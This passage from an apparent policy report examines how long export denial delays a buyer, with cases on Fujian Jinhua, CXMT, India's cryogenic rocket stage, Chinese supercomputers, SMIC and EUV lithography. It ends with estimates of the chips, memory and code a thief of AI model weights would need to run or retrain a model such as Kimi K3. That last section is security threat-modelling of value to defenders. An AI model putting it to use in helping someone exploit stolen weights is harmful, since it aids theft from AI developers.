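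The two results are compatible. UMC's plea establishes that it had a stolen secret, and its admissions about Wang describe what it did with one file, but neither proves what Jinhua knew or received. They do lend some support to Commerce's phrase "likely U.S.-origin technology", since UMC was developing the process that Jinhua would use.

So the United States withheld the input from a company that no court ever found to have stolen anything. Supporters of the order can fairly reply that Commerce was judging a future risk to American suppliers, which a trial about past conduct could not settle. The weaker standard of proof also let Commerce act before full production began, but a government that acts that early will sometimes ruin an innocent company. The case is a good test of how fast a refusal can work, but not of how much the stolen files were worth.

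### What Jinhua makes now

Jinhua eventually restarted with help from Huawei, a Chinese electronics company that was itself under American restrictions. In November 2022, *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei* (Lu, 2022) cited a Nikkei report that Huawei engineers had arrived at the plant and that Jinhua was refitting it to make logic chips, which process data. The next month, *Huawei leading China chip dream revival* (Manners, 2022), also citing Nikkei, reported that construction had resumed.

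The best evidence of later production is an 8-gigabit DDR4 memory chip from Jinhua. TechInsights' *JHICC CA4S8G16V 25nm 8Gb DDR4 DRAM Array Process Analysis* (2025) examines the chip and attributes it to the company's own 25-nanometre process. (The figure is a rough label for how small a chip's features are.) The chip proves that Jinhua could make DRAM by the autumn of 2025, but it doesn't show how much the company made.

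Figures for Jinhua's output are less reliable. Huxiu put it at a steady 40,000 wafers a month in August 2026, with 60,000 planned for that year. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) gives 40,000 to 50,000, about 90 percent of it for Huawei, but says its capacity figures rest largely on anonymous reports. In May 2026, Liu's *Chinese memory module makers ramp up production* still described another company as "widely regarded as China's only domestic DRAM maker" to have reached mass production. If Jinhua does sell nearly all its output to Huawei, that might explain why the rest of the industry had hardly noticed Jinhua's production.

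None of these accounts identifies the machines Jinhua uses. It presumably kept the foreign equipment from its pilot line, but 40,000 wafers a month is eight times what that line produced. The extra machines may have been Chinese, second-hand, or ones that suppliers delivered before the order but never installed. Servicing is easier to explain. According to Nikkei Asia's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess*, Huawei hired hundreds of engineers with experience at companies including Applied Materials and KLA. These engineers could have replaced some of the help that Jinhua lost in 2018.

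DDR4 is an old type of chip that bigger manufacturers are phasing out in favour of newer ones. Their withdrawal made DDR4 scarce, and prices rose by as much as 50 percent in the first quarter of 2026. This was lucky for Jinhua, whose DDR4 chips should have lost most of their value according to the fifth check.

### Comparison with CXMT

Among companies that were not cut off, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) of Hefei, also known as Innotron, is the closest comparison to Jinhua. Both companies began in 2016, had state money and aimed at the same market. After the order, analysts at Samsung Securities wrote that most market watchers expected both to be forced out. Commerce considered listing CXMT but, according to Huxiu, had not done so by August 2026. CXMT could therefore keep buying foreign equipment, except for the advanced tools that the United States restricted for China generally from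 2022.

| | Fujian Jinhua | CXMT |
|---|---|---|
| Position in 2018 | Pilot line of 5,000 wafers a month | Installing equipment, with trial production due late in the year |
| Source of its process | Joint development with UMC | Patents and documents from a bankrupt German company; engineers hired from foreign firms |
| Capacity in 2020 | No confirmed production | 40,000 wafers a month |
| Capacity in 2026 | 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month | About 300,000 wafers a month at three factories |
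| Main products in 2026 | DDR4 | DDR5 and low-power memory for phones |

The CXMT figure for 2020 comes from Maruccia's *Chinese memory maker CXMT's output has grown from 40,000 to 720,000 wafers*. The 2026 figures come from Tom's Hardware, which ranks CXMT fourth in the world, with 9.5 percent of DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

If Jinhua would otherwise have kept pace with CXMT, the cutoff delayed it by roughly two to six and a half years. The range is wide because Jinhua reached 40,000 wafers a month at some time between December 2022, when builders had only just returned, and August 2026. Jinhua's own target of full production around the end of 2018 implies a longer delay, but that target was probably too optimistic. According to Evertiq, the research firm DRAMeXchange forecast in 2018 that the two companies would have a combined capacity of 250,000 wafers a month in 2020–2021.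 CXMT had less than a sixth of that in 2020, although it faced no such order.

Jinhua might not have kept pace with CXMT, which had firmer control of its technology. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) traces that technology to Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. CXMT's leaders have claimed to hold about 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents, and in December 2019 CXMT licensed a large set of its patents. CXMT also recruited Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years in senior research posts at Qimonda and its parent companies. He could tell CXMT's engineers which of Qimonda's design choices to keep and how to move a memory cell from the laboratory to the factory. No partner could take this knowledge from CXMT in a week, the way UMC took its own from Jinhua.

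CXMT's backers were patient too. Hefei's state investors provided 80 percent of the first phase's 18 billion yuan, and the company made no annual profit until 2025, by which time it had accumulated about 36.65 billion yuan in losses. Jinhua's backers had also spent heavily, but nobody knows whether they would have tolerated losses for that long. Huxiu also points out that China's other chip suppliers had improved by the time CXMT reached mass production.

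Jinhua and CXMT both came under suspicion of technology theft, but only Jinhua lost its toolmakers. South Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to CXMT. Those charges are against individuals, and Jinhua was acquitted, so neither company's record settles whether it had stolen technology.

The comparison is good evidence that the cutoff stopped Jinhua in 2018 and 2019, because Jinhua's suppliers left within days, while CXMT kept its suppliers and carried on. It is weaker evidence about the following years, when Jinhua's dependence on UMC might have caused trouble even if it had all the machines it needed. It also shows the limits of cutting off a single company. Commerce had wanted to protect American memory makers from a new Chinese competitor, and within eight years they faced a larger one. They were at little risk of collapse, however, since a worldwide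 memory shortage had raised Micron's operating margin to 84 percent in early 2026.

Foreign suppliers still limit what CXMT can do. It has no extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns, so it has to repeat several manufacturing steps instead. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT's DDR5 costs over 30 percent more per bit than that of its three larger rivals, and suspect that limited equipment and a lack of know-how still hold down its yields. CXMT could still make large profits at 2026 prices.

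## Estimating how long denial lasts

The seventh check is to estimate how many years refusing to supply an input will delay a thief, or the country that supports him. Jinhua lost its foreign toolmakers in 2018 but was making memory chips again by the autumn of 2025. Refusal slows the buyer at once, but it also gives him a reason to make the input himself and removes the foreign competition from his home market.

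### Delay and spur

The argument for denial is that a buyer who is refused an input has to go without it, use something worse, or spend years learning to make it. The supplier keeps improving the input during those years, so the buyer's own version may be out of date by the time it is ready.

The argument against denial is that it gives the home producer customers. While the import is available, local factories prefer it, so the home producer has no sales to fund research and never learns how its product behaves in real production. Denial also costs the foreign supplier those customers and some of the money for its own research, as ITIF argues about American chipmakers in *Decoupling Risks* (2025). Crosignani, Han and colleagues found in *Securing Technological Leadership?* that American suppliers affected by export controls struggled to find new customers and lost $130 billion in market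 value.

Both arguments can be right, but about different years. Suppose a country would take 20 years to make an input if it could import it freely, because it would have little reason to hurry, but only eight if the supplier refused to sell. Under a refusal, the country goes without the input for eight years. After that, the supplier is worse off than if it had kept selling, because the country has become independent 12 years early. A government that wants to stop a thief from using a design that will be obsolete in five years need not worry much about the country becoming independent after eight.

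The eight years in this example could be longer or shorter depending on several conditions, including the size of the home market. A new machine costs about as much to develop whether its maker sells twenty or two thousand, so a large market makes development easier to pay for. China spent a record $49.5 billion on chip-factory equipment in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026).

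Denying more separate inputs, by contrast, makes denial last longer. If a machine needs ten denied components, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of a home-made replacement within eight years, the chance of having all ten by then is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent.

State funding can support a producer that no private investor would. It helps most with work that more people can do at once, and less with tests that must be run in sequence. Denial may also lead a government to spend more on spying. Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano (2019), in *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development*, point out that a state barred from buying a technology can develop it, obtain it by subterfuge, or do both.

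If the buyer can still get a near-equivalent, he loses less and the home producer gains fewer customers. James Lewis (2014), in *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, told a congressional commission that the Western arms sanctions of 1989 hindered China's defence industry less every year. He thought the main reason was that the sanctions left advanced commercial technology on sale.

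### India's cryogenic rocket stage

India had state funding but a tiny home market. To launch heavy communications satellites itself, it needed a cryogenic upper stage, a top rocket section that burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen. This combination gives more push per kilogram of fuel than most others. But hydrogen is liquid only below about −253°C, so the pumps, seals and valves have to work in extreme cold.

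In 1991 the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) agreed to buy rocket engines, and the technology for making them, from the Soviet agency Glavkosmos. The United States objected that the technology could help India build missiles, and imposed sanctions on both organisations in May 1992. In 1993 Russia backed out of transferring the technology but offered to sell additional finished stages.

ISRO had been studying cryogenic engines since the early 1980s and had worked on a small experimental one when it began a project to build a full-sized stage in 1994. The stage failed on its first flight, in April 2010, and succeeded on its second, on 5 January 2014.

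India took about twenty years to make its own stage, but the refusal probably caused only part of that time. China needed more than twenty years to master the Spey engine, even with drawings, machines and British training. The refusal delayed ISRO by about thirteen years if it would have needed ten years from the 1991 contract with Russian help, or by about eight if it would have needed fifteen.

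The effect on India's satellite launches was smaller still. India bought seven Russian stages, which presumably made building its own less urgent, and first flew one in April 2001. ISRO also had few chances to practise, since the rocket flew only eight times between April 2001 and January 2014. A larger Indian cryogenic engine worked on its first orbital flight, in June 2017, which suggests that ISRO's experience with the earlier engine had helped.

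### China's supercomputers

China seems to have replaced American processors much faster. In February 2015 the US Commerce Department put three Chinese supercomputing centres on its Entity List, along with the Chinese military university that had built Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer. It also refused Intel a licence to supply processors for upgrading Tianhe-2. In June 2016 Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese computer with Chinese processors, took first place in the TOP500 world ranking. It performed 93 quadrillion calculations a second on the ranking's test, compared with Tianhe-2's 34 quadrillion.

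Sixteen months is too short to design a new processor and build a computer with about 40,000 of them, so the refusal cannot have started this work. An earlier computer in the Sunway series had already used Chinese processors in 2011. The refusal may have brought the project more money or attention, but China would probably have built TaihuLight anyway.

Tianhe-2 is better evidence of the delay, because it was the computer that lost its supplier. Its builders had planned to raise its speed to about 100 quadrillion calculations a second in 2015. They had to develop a Chinese accelerator to replace Intel's, and the upgraded computer appeared in the June 2018 ranking at 61 quadrillion. It still used Intel's main processors. The refusal seems to have delayed the upgrade by two or three years and made it slower than planned.

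TaihuLight was also less capable than its rank suggested. In 2016 it was slower than Tianhe-2 on a test that, like many scientific programs, moves more data between processors and memory than the ranking test does. A substitute that equals the original for one purpose may be much worse for another.

### SMIC and the machines it already had

China's chip industry has a huge home market and generous state funding, but foreign governments have denied it many inputs at once. The most important are lithography machines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the older kind. The best of these, called immersion machines, put a layer of water over the wafer to sharpen the pattern. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML sells, use light of a much shorter wavelength to print the finest patterns.

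SMIC ordered an EUV machine in 2018. The Dutch government blocked the sale the next year under American pressure. Export controls have kept every EUV machine out of China since, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. The United States put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, and in October 2022 it restricted sales of tools for making advanced chips anywhere in China.

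SMIC kept using DUV machines. Its 7-nanometre processor appeared in a Huawei phone in August 2023, about five years after Taiwan's TSMC, the leading foundry, began making 7-nanometre chips. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes SMIC's chips to machines it had stockpiled from ASML before the restrictions. The EUV ban cannot explain the five-year lag, because TSMC also used immersion DUV machines for its first 7-nanometre chips. SMIC had already been about four years behind TSMC in the previous major generation, so the controls had not set it back much by 2023.

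EUV machines matter more for later generations of chips. TSMC started using them to make 5-nanometre chips in 2020 and is now making 2-nanometre ones. AI Futures Project says that SMIC has been trying to make 5-nanometre chips but has apparently not achieved a viable yield. The Kirin 9030 Pro, which SMIC made for Huawei, was the most advanced chip produced in China when it came out in late 2025. Kwang and Lee, in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, cite an assessment by the research firm SemiAnalysis that it performed like the chip in a three-year-old flagship phone.

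### Chinese-made tools

China was trying to replace imported tools long before the controls. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) was founded in 2002 to make DUV machines, and a national plan set the goal of making EUV machines in 2015. But Chinese chipmakers had little interest in SMEE's products while they could buy ASML's. A Chinese executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to use a home-grown lithography machine in its factory.

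Sales of other Chinese tools have grown rapidly since then. Tom's Hardware cites industry figures that Chinese equipment made up 35 percent of Chinese factories' equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier. The share was over 40 percent for tools that etch wafers or deposit thin films on them, 25 percent for measuring tools and 18 percent for lithography tools, which were mostly for packaging and older kinds of chip. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that the flash-memory maker YMTC, which once bought about half its equipment from American companies, is moving towards factories with mostly Chinese tools.

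This is good evidence that denial can create customers for domestic producers, though denial was not the only cause. Since the end of 2025, the Chinese government has required chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic producers. It could have made a similar rule without foreign controls, but chipmakers would then have had more reason to resist it.

Lithography is improving more slowly. By July 2026 the state-owned company Aishengna had begun producing immersion DUV machines, according to a source quoted in The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. It reportedly planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, whereas ASML delivers roughly 130 in a typical year. Chinese chipmakers are to test the first machines, not use them for volume production. The Chinese machine that SMIC began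 testing in 2025 is similar in design to a model ASML introduced in about 2008.

These machines also contain many critical parts from Japan, and late deliveries of those parts have limited output. A country that replaces a denied machine can therefore still depend on foreign parts. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would go further by banning sales of immersion machines to five Chinese companies, including SMIC, and servicing of the machines they already have. Some Chinese factories have prepared by hiring independent engineers and buying spare parts on the grey market.

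### The EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret government project in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, which filled nearly an entire factory floor. Its builders had used parts from old ASML machines and second-hand components, bought through intermediaries that hid the buyer. People in the project told Reuters that building it would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees. The prototype generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip.

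Optics are a major obstacle, since even ASML relies on a single supplier, Germany's Zeiss, for some of its mirrors. Heise's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* explains that if such a mirror were as big as the Earth, its largest bump would be the size of a toy car. Chinese suppliers reportedly cannot make mirrors that smooth.

The light source is also weak. A group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with about 600 watts in ASML's production machines. In October 2026, a startup called Langdao Silex showed a prototype source that it said had 90 percent Chinese components. The Russian technology site iXBT reports a stated output of just over 15 watts and a continuous running time of over 100 hours (*Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии*, 2026). The company expects to start series production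 in three to five years.

A light source is only one part of a lithography machine. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean EUV specialist, who thinks China may be publicising the light source to persuade the United States that US restrictions are pointless. Experts Jo consulted doubted that China could develop a viable machine within a decade. That same month, a Huawei executive confirmed that China was developing an EUV machine but gave no date.

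Forecasts differ partly because they are about different events.

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government's target, according to Reuters | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 |
| Reuters' sources | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2030 |
| UBS, cited by TrendForce | High-volume production of immersion DUV machines | 2028–2031 |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale 7-nanometre production on Chinese DUV machines | 2032–2038 |
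| UBS, cited by TrendForce | Chinese EUV machines | Unlikely before about 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale 5-nanometre production on Chinese EUV machines | 2037–2044 |

AI Futures Project got its EUV range by assuming that China would take as long as ASML and its partners. They took 23 years, from the start of commercial EUV development in 1997 to 5-nanometre production in 2020. China's effort might have started in 2015 or 2021, so the same pace gives 2038 or 2044. AI Futures Project also judged China's 2025 prototype to be roughly equal to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008, which were 12 to 14 years from commercial use, and this gives 2037 to 2039.

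China could be faster, because it knows which approaches worked and can hire or steal from ASML. For example, it does not need to repeat ASML's experiments with xenon as the light source, since ASML eventually succeeded with tin droplets. But Chinese component makers are less experienced than ASML's suppliers were, and SMIC is a less capable testing partner than TSMC. A single precedent is weak evidence for an exact date, but better evidence that a working prototype may be more than a decade from commercial use.

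### Studies of sanctioned firms

Economists have tried to measure how much sanctions spur targeted firms to innovate, usually with a method called difference-in-differences. They take the change in, for example, research spending at Chinese firms after the United States put them on the Entity List, and subtract the change at other firms over the same period. The result is the effect of the sanctions if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

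Studies conflict on whether sanctions spur innovation. Cao, De Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper, found that sanctions reduced patenting, and Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no increase in research spending. But *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* and *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* both found that they do. *美国实体清单制裁对我国上市公司全要素生产率的同群效应分析*, a Chinese study, found that sanctions spurred productivity across whole industries.

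| Study | Firms | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Sanctioned Chinese firms with patents | Firms not on the list | Fewer and lower-quality patents; less effect on firms that already had many |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Chinese firms, 2015–2022 | Matched firms with similar characteristics | No increase in research spending or in its intensity |
| *The Impact of U.S. Entity List* | Companies traded on Chinese stock exchanges, 2017–2022 | Other traded companies | More patent applications and research spending, mainly where competition was intense |
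| *U.S.–China trade conflicts* | Publicly traded Chinese manufacturers | Other traded manufacturers | Research intensity up 16.58 percent the next year, partly through government subsidies |
| The Chinese productivity study | Traded companies, 2016–2022 | Companies in industries not affected by the list | Higher productivity, especially at private and smaller firms |

The choice of firms may explain some of the disagreement. Publicly traded companies are usually larger than others and can raise money more easily, so they may be better able to respond to a sanction.

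The measures differ as well. Research intensity usually means research spending as a share of sales, so it rises when sales fall. If research spending stayed the same, a 14 percent fall in sales would raise intensity by about 16 percent. Sanctioned firms do seem to shrink, losing revenue, staff and assets relative to other firms, though without a clear effect on their solvency. The government subsidies in the manufacturing study suggest that some of the increase in research was real, but how much is uncertain.

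It is also hard to find firms that the sanctions did not affect. When the United States lists a Chinese company, investors tend to bid up the shares of its Chinese suppliers, presumably because they expect those suppliers to replace American ones. The suppliers and the company's competitors have also increased their research and patenting. A study that uses such firms for comparison will underestimate how much the sanctions spurred research. It may also overestimate the effect, because the United States tends to list companies it expects to advance quickly, and some of them would have increased their research anyway.

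### Patents and working substitutes

Even a reliable increase in patents would not show that a country could replace the denied input. A firm can patent an idea without having turned it into a product. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and a hundred patents on light sources would not help a firm make a smooth enough mirror. Firms may also file more patents because a government rewards them for it.

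Patent filings can also fall for reasons unrelated to ability. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that Chinese applications in the United States fell by 9 to 40 percent compared with applications elsewhere. The paper suggests that Chinese companies had less reason to file patents for a shrinking market.

UBS treats the growth in Chinese patents for light sources and lasers as an important sign of technological maturity. That is reasonable if the patents show that more engineers are working on the right problems, but sales and factory use are better evidence of a substitute. SMEE built a prototype 90-nanometre DUV machine in 2011, but AI Futures Project says it has made no commercial sales since.

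### Stating the estimate

An estimate of how long denial will last should specify exactly what the buyer is waiting for. In August 2025, forecasters answering Metaculus' *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023) gave a median date of November 2027, with half of the probability between September 2025 and October 2030. That range at least shows how uncertain they were. But AI Futures Project objects that a single prototype might satisfy the question's wording many years before the machines could produce chips in volume.

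The estimate also needs the date on which the buyer would have had the input without the refusal. Suppose that SMIC had received its EUV machine and made 5-nanometre chips in volume between 2023 and 2025, three to five years after TSMC. This is a guess from SMIC's earlier lag. The complete estimate might then be:

| Part of the estimate | Chinese EUV machines |
|---|---|
| What the buyer is waiting for | Large-scale 5-nanometre production on Chinese-made machines |
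| Date with free access | 2023–2025 |
| Date with a substitute | 2037–2044 |
| Delay | 12–21 years |
| Quality of the substitute | Probably slower and less reliable than ASML's at first |
| Cost of the substitute | Unknown; ASML's most advanced machines cost more than $200 million each |

The delay lasts 12 years at the shortest (2025 to 2037) and 21 years at the longest (2023 to 2044). This range reflects different assumptions about the starting dates and is not a statistical confidence interval. An assessor who thinks that hiring, spying and state funding will save China several years should use an earlier date for the substitute and state how much earlier. The estimate would also be shorter if SMIC could make 5-nanometre chips profitably with DUV machines, because China could then obtain the chips before it had the substitute.

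The delay also ends earlier for a government that will put up with low yields than for a commercial buyer.

The assessor should decide in advance what evidence would change the estimate. Tom's Hardware suggests watching for production wafers from an Aishengna machine with published speed and yield, deliveries close to the 20 machines planned for 2027, and a first wafer from the EUV prototype before 2028. Repeat orders from SMIC would be especially informative, because SMIC would be risking its own production. The estimate should get longer if the United States and its allies stop servicing ASML machines in China or cut off the supply of Japanese parts for Chinese machines, and shorter if Chinese companies learn to make those parts themselves.

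## Calculating the hardware stolen model weights need

China's slow progress with chip-making machines matters to a thief of AI model weights only if he needs more chips than he can already get. Weights, like the software Sinovel stole, are closer to a finished product than to a blueprint. The number of chips the thief needs depends on what he wants to do with the model.

The chips need enough memory to hold the weights and working data, and they must do arithmetic fast enough to produce text at a useful rate. Both requirements can be estimated from Kimi K3, a model of 2.8 trillion parameters whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Engineers have measured K3 on many kinds of hardware, whereas the leading closed developers do not publish the size of their models. A thief would presumably want a better model than K3, since anyone can download K3. Moonshot AI's launch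 announcement, *Kimi K3*, says the model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two closed American models.

### Memory

K3 stores most of its parameters in four bits, or half a byte, each. The weights should therefore fill:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes, or 1,400 gigabytes (GB)

An AI accelerator runs a model from its own fast memory. No single chip has enough to hold K3, so engineers divide the model among several. K3 would need at least 18 chips with 80 GB each (1,400 GB ÷ 80 GB = 17.5) or 15 chips with 96 GB each.

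The file that Moonshot released is larger, at 1.56 terabytes according to Lambda, a company that rents out AI chips. This raises the minimum to 20 chips of 80 GB or 17 of 96 GB. Part of the difference arises because the four-bit format also stores an eight-bit scale factor for each group of 32 parameters, which brings the total to 4.25 bits per parameter, or 1.49 terabytes. The rest probably comes from the parts that Moonshot did not compress to four bits. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists the attention layers and the image-processing component among these.

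Moonshot trained K3 to work well at four bits, but a stolen model might not be so compact. A model of the same size stored at 16 bits would take up 5.6 terabytes, filling the memory of 70 chips with 80 GB each. The thief could compress it himself, but its answers might get worse.

The chips also need memory for working data. Models read and write text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word, and they cache each conversation's tokens to avoid processing them again. The chip maker AMD calculated the memory K3 needs on eight of its MI355X chips. The weights take 205 GB on each chip, which is more than an eighth of their total size because every chip needs a copy of some parts. The main cache for one conversation of a million tokens, K3's maximum, adds about 14.5 GB per chip. An MI355X has 288 GB, which leaves room for about five conversations of that length, or hundreds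 of short ones.

Published set-ups are close to these minimums. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a free program for running AI models, K3 barely fits on one machine with eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips. It needs 16 B200s, which have less memory. vLLM's recipe *Kimi-K3* (2026) uses 16 of the older H200s. NVIDIA uses 32 H200s or 16 GB300s, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips with very fast connections between them. The larger numbers are for serving many users efficiently, which a thief who wants the model only for himself doesn't need to do.

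### Arithmetic

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its parameters belong to groups called experts, and for each token the model selects 16 of 896, plus two that it always uses. The next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory, but only about 104 billion parameters take part in producing any one token. Each active parameter requires roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition:

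104 billion × 2 = 208 billion operations per token

A chip that performs a quadrillion operations a second, about the rate of NVIDIA's H100 at 16-bit precision, could therefore process at most 4,800 tokens a second, including the tokens in the user's question.

Real systems usually run far below this limit. In vLLM's tests, 16 GB300 chips produced 118 tokens a second for a single user. Each chip therefore performed about 1.5 trillion operations a second, less than 0.2 percent of a quadrillion, even though the GB300 is much faster than the H100. With only one user, the chips spend most of their time fetching weights from memory and exchanging results. With many users, a chip can fetch a weight once and apply it to all their tokens. The thief therefore needs at least enough chips to hold K3 in memory, and more if those chips can't produce as much text as he wants.

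### Measured output

Adding chips barely speeds up a single conversation. vLLM measured 111 tokens a second on eight GB300s and 118 on 16. Speculative decoding, in which a small second model predicts the next few tokens and K3 checks them all at once, raised the speed to 331 tokens a second on eight chips and 370 on 16.

Lambda tested 32 simultaneous requests on 16 B200s, which generated 298 output tokens a second in total, or about 19 per chip. Each user got 9.3 tokens a second, or about seven words, which is faster than most people read. But K3 writes long reasoning before it answers, and if that reasoning takes 5,000 tokens, the user waits nine minutes for the answer to begin.

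SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B200* reports a much higher figure of 3,976 tokens a second per chip, with each user receiving 50 a second. This figure counts input as well as output, and the test simulates coding agents, programs that use a model to work through a task in many steps. Agents keep resending the same long instructions and files, which the chips can mostly read from the cache. Moonshot says that more than 90 percent of the input to its own service during coding work is already in the cache. Each chip produced about 200 output tokens a second if 5 percent of SemiAnalysis' tokens were output, and about 40 if 1 percent were.

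With many requests at once, each chip produces roughly 20 to 200 output tokens a second. With a single conversation, the rate falls to about 7 to 14 tokens a second per chip without speculative decoding. The figure of 20 comes from a simple set-up soon after release, so a competent team would probably do better.

### How many chips each use needs

The table uses the range of 20 to 200 tokens to estimate how many chips thousands of agents or a public service would need. For a single copy, memory determines the number of chips. The training estimates assume chips that can perform a quadrillion operations a second and run at 30 percent utilization.

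| Use | Assumed workload | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| One copy for a few operators | Up to about 300 output tokens a second | 8–20, depending on memory per chip |
| 5,000 agents at once | 20 output tokens a second each, on average | 500–5,000 |
| A service for 10 million people a day | 10,000 output tokens each per day | 6,000–58,000, and more at busy times |
| Further training | 1 trillion tokens | 1,000 for 24 days |
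| Training a new model of the same size | 30 trillion tokens | 10,000 for 72 days |

The workloads are guesses, and the number of chips needed is proportional to them. A stolen model with twice as many active parameters would need roughly twice as many chips for every workload except the single copy, which depends mainly on the total number of parameters.

A shortage of chips is very unlikely to stop a thief from running one copy. At the retail rental price that SemiAnalysis uses, $2.60 an hour for a B200, 16 chips cost about $1,000 a day. One copy could be valuable, for example for hacking. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a British and American government test on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through. K3 completed the test once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times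 in ten. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards. A thief who stole one of those models could therefore gain an ability that downloading K3 would not provide.

Chips become a constraint when the thief wants to run thousands of agents. A large company or a government could probably find 500 chips, but 5,000 might mean taking them from other projects. Whether it does depends on the country's stock and who else has a claim to it. The thief can run fewer agents, or run them more slowly, so a shortage would reduce what he gains from the theft without eliminating it.

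A public service needs many more chips, even when its operator owns the model. The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within days of launching its own model, K3, because demand had nearly exhausted its capacity. The article quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who expected that serving K3 to millions of people would cost Moonshot billions of dollars in chips and energy. Moonshot's service was also slow. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives its output speed as 32.9 tokens a second, less than a third of what vLLM achieved for a single user.

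A thief may not want to run a public service anyway. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he describes as hastily written, argues that a state could not make money from one because the original developer has more chips and lower costs. He thinks stealing a model before its release and using it privately to speed up AI research would be more valuable. His argument is convincing if the thief wants a profit, but a government might accept losses to avoid depending on foreign models. In June 2026, for example, an American export order led one developer to disable its two most advanced models for all users, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

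### Further training and research

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, three times as many as running the model, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. For K3, that is 624 billion operations per token. On the assumptions in the table, training on a trillion tokens would take 1,000 chips about 24 days.

Training also needs more memory. A common method keeps about 16 bytes for each parameter, including a precise copy of the weights and a record of recent adjustments. At that rate, K3 would need 45 terabytes, or 560 chips with 80 GB each. Methods that train only a small set of added parameters need much less extra memory, so a thief could adapt the model to one narrow task with far fewer chips than it would take to improve the model generally.

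Training a successor would need the most chips. The estimate of 10,000 chips for 72 days leaves out failed runs and preliminary experiments. Stolen weights could spare the thief the original training run, but they would not help much with the next one unless the model was good at research. Such a model could propose and program experiments faster than people, but it would still need chips to run them.

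Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. They conclude that most countries can realistically run models on their own hardware but cannot train new ones as fast as the leaders do. Similarly, a thief with few chips could use a stolen model, but like East Germany's memory chips, it would fall behind as other developers released better ones.

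### Code and engineers

Besides the weights and chips, the thief needs code that combines the numbers in the right order and divides the work among the chips. General-purpose programs such as vLLM do most of this, but developers have to adapt them to each new design. According to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), K3 breaks most of the assumptions built into such software. K3 mixes two kinds of attention, the mechanism that relates a token to earlier ones, and each needs its own form of cache. LMSYS needed one program to run K3 and another to train it further.

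Moonshot helped the developers of vLLM. In a post published shortly before the weights came out, vLLM (2026) explained that supporting a model on the day of its release depends on the model's developer sharing details early and on testing with the real weights. A thief would not get this help, although Banerjee thinks that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the developer's other secrets too.

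Some of what the thief needs to know is easy to overlook. K3's answers can become very unstable if the software does not send all the model's earlier reasoning back to it with each new message. Lambda found that its two linked machines froze the first time they exchanged data unless it changed certain settings. People who tried to copy a laser from documents failed because of similar details. But a software engineer can test a fix in minutes or hours, whereas a turbine-blade maker may wait months for a result.

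Good engineers also reduce the number of chips needed. Apart from speculative decoding, vLLM describes several changes that each made K3 roughly 6 to 10 percent faster. One outside programmer improved part of the code for the H100, and vLLM's developers tested his work on newer chips within a day. A thief hiding his theft could not ask the public for help like this.

The thief could, however, use software that others have published. vLLM's new cache system works for other models with a similar design, so the more a stolen model resembles public ones, the less code the thief has to write. A capable stolen model might also help the thief run it faster. Moonshot says that late in development, an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the small programs that perform a model's basic calculations on a chip.

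### Running models on other makers' chips

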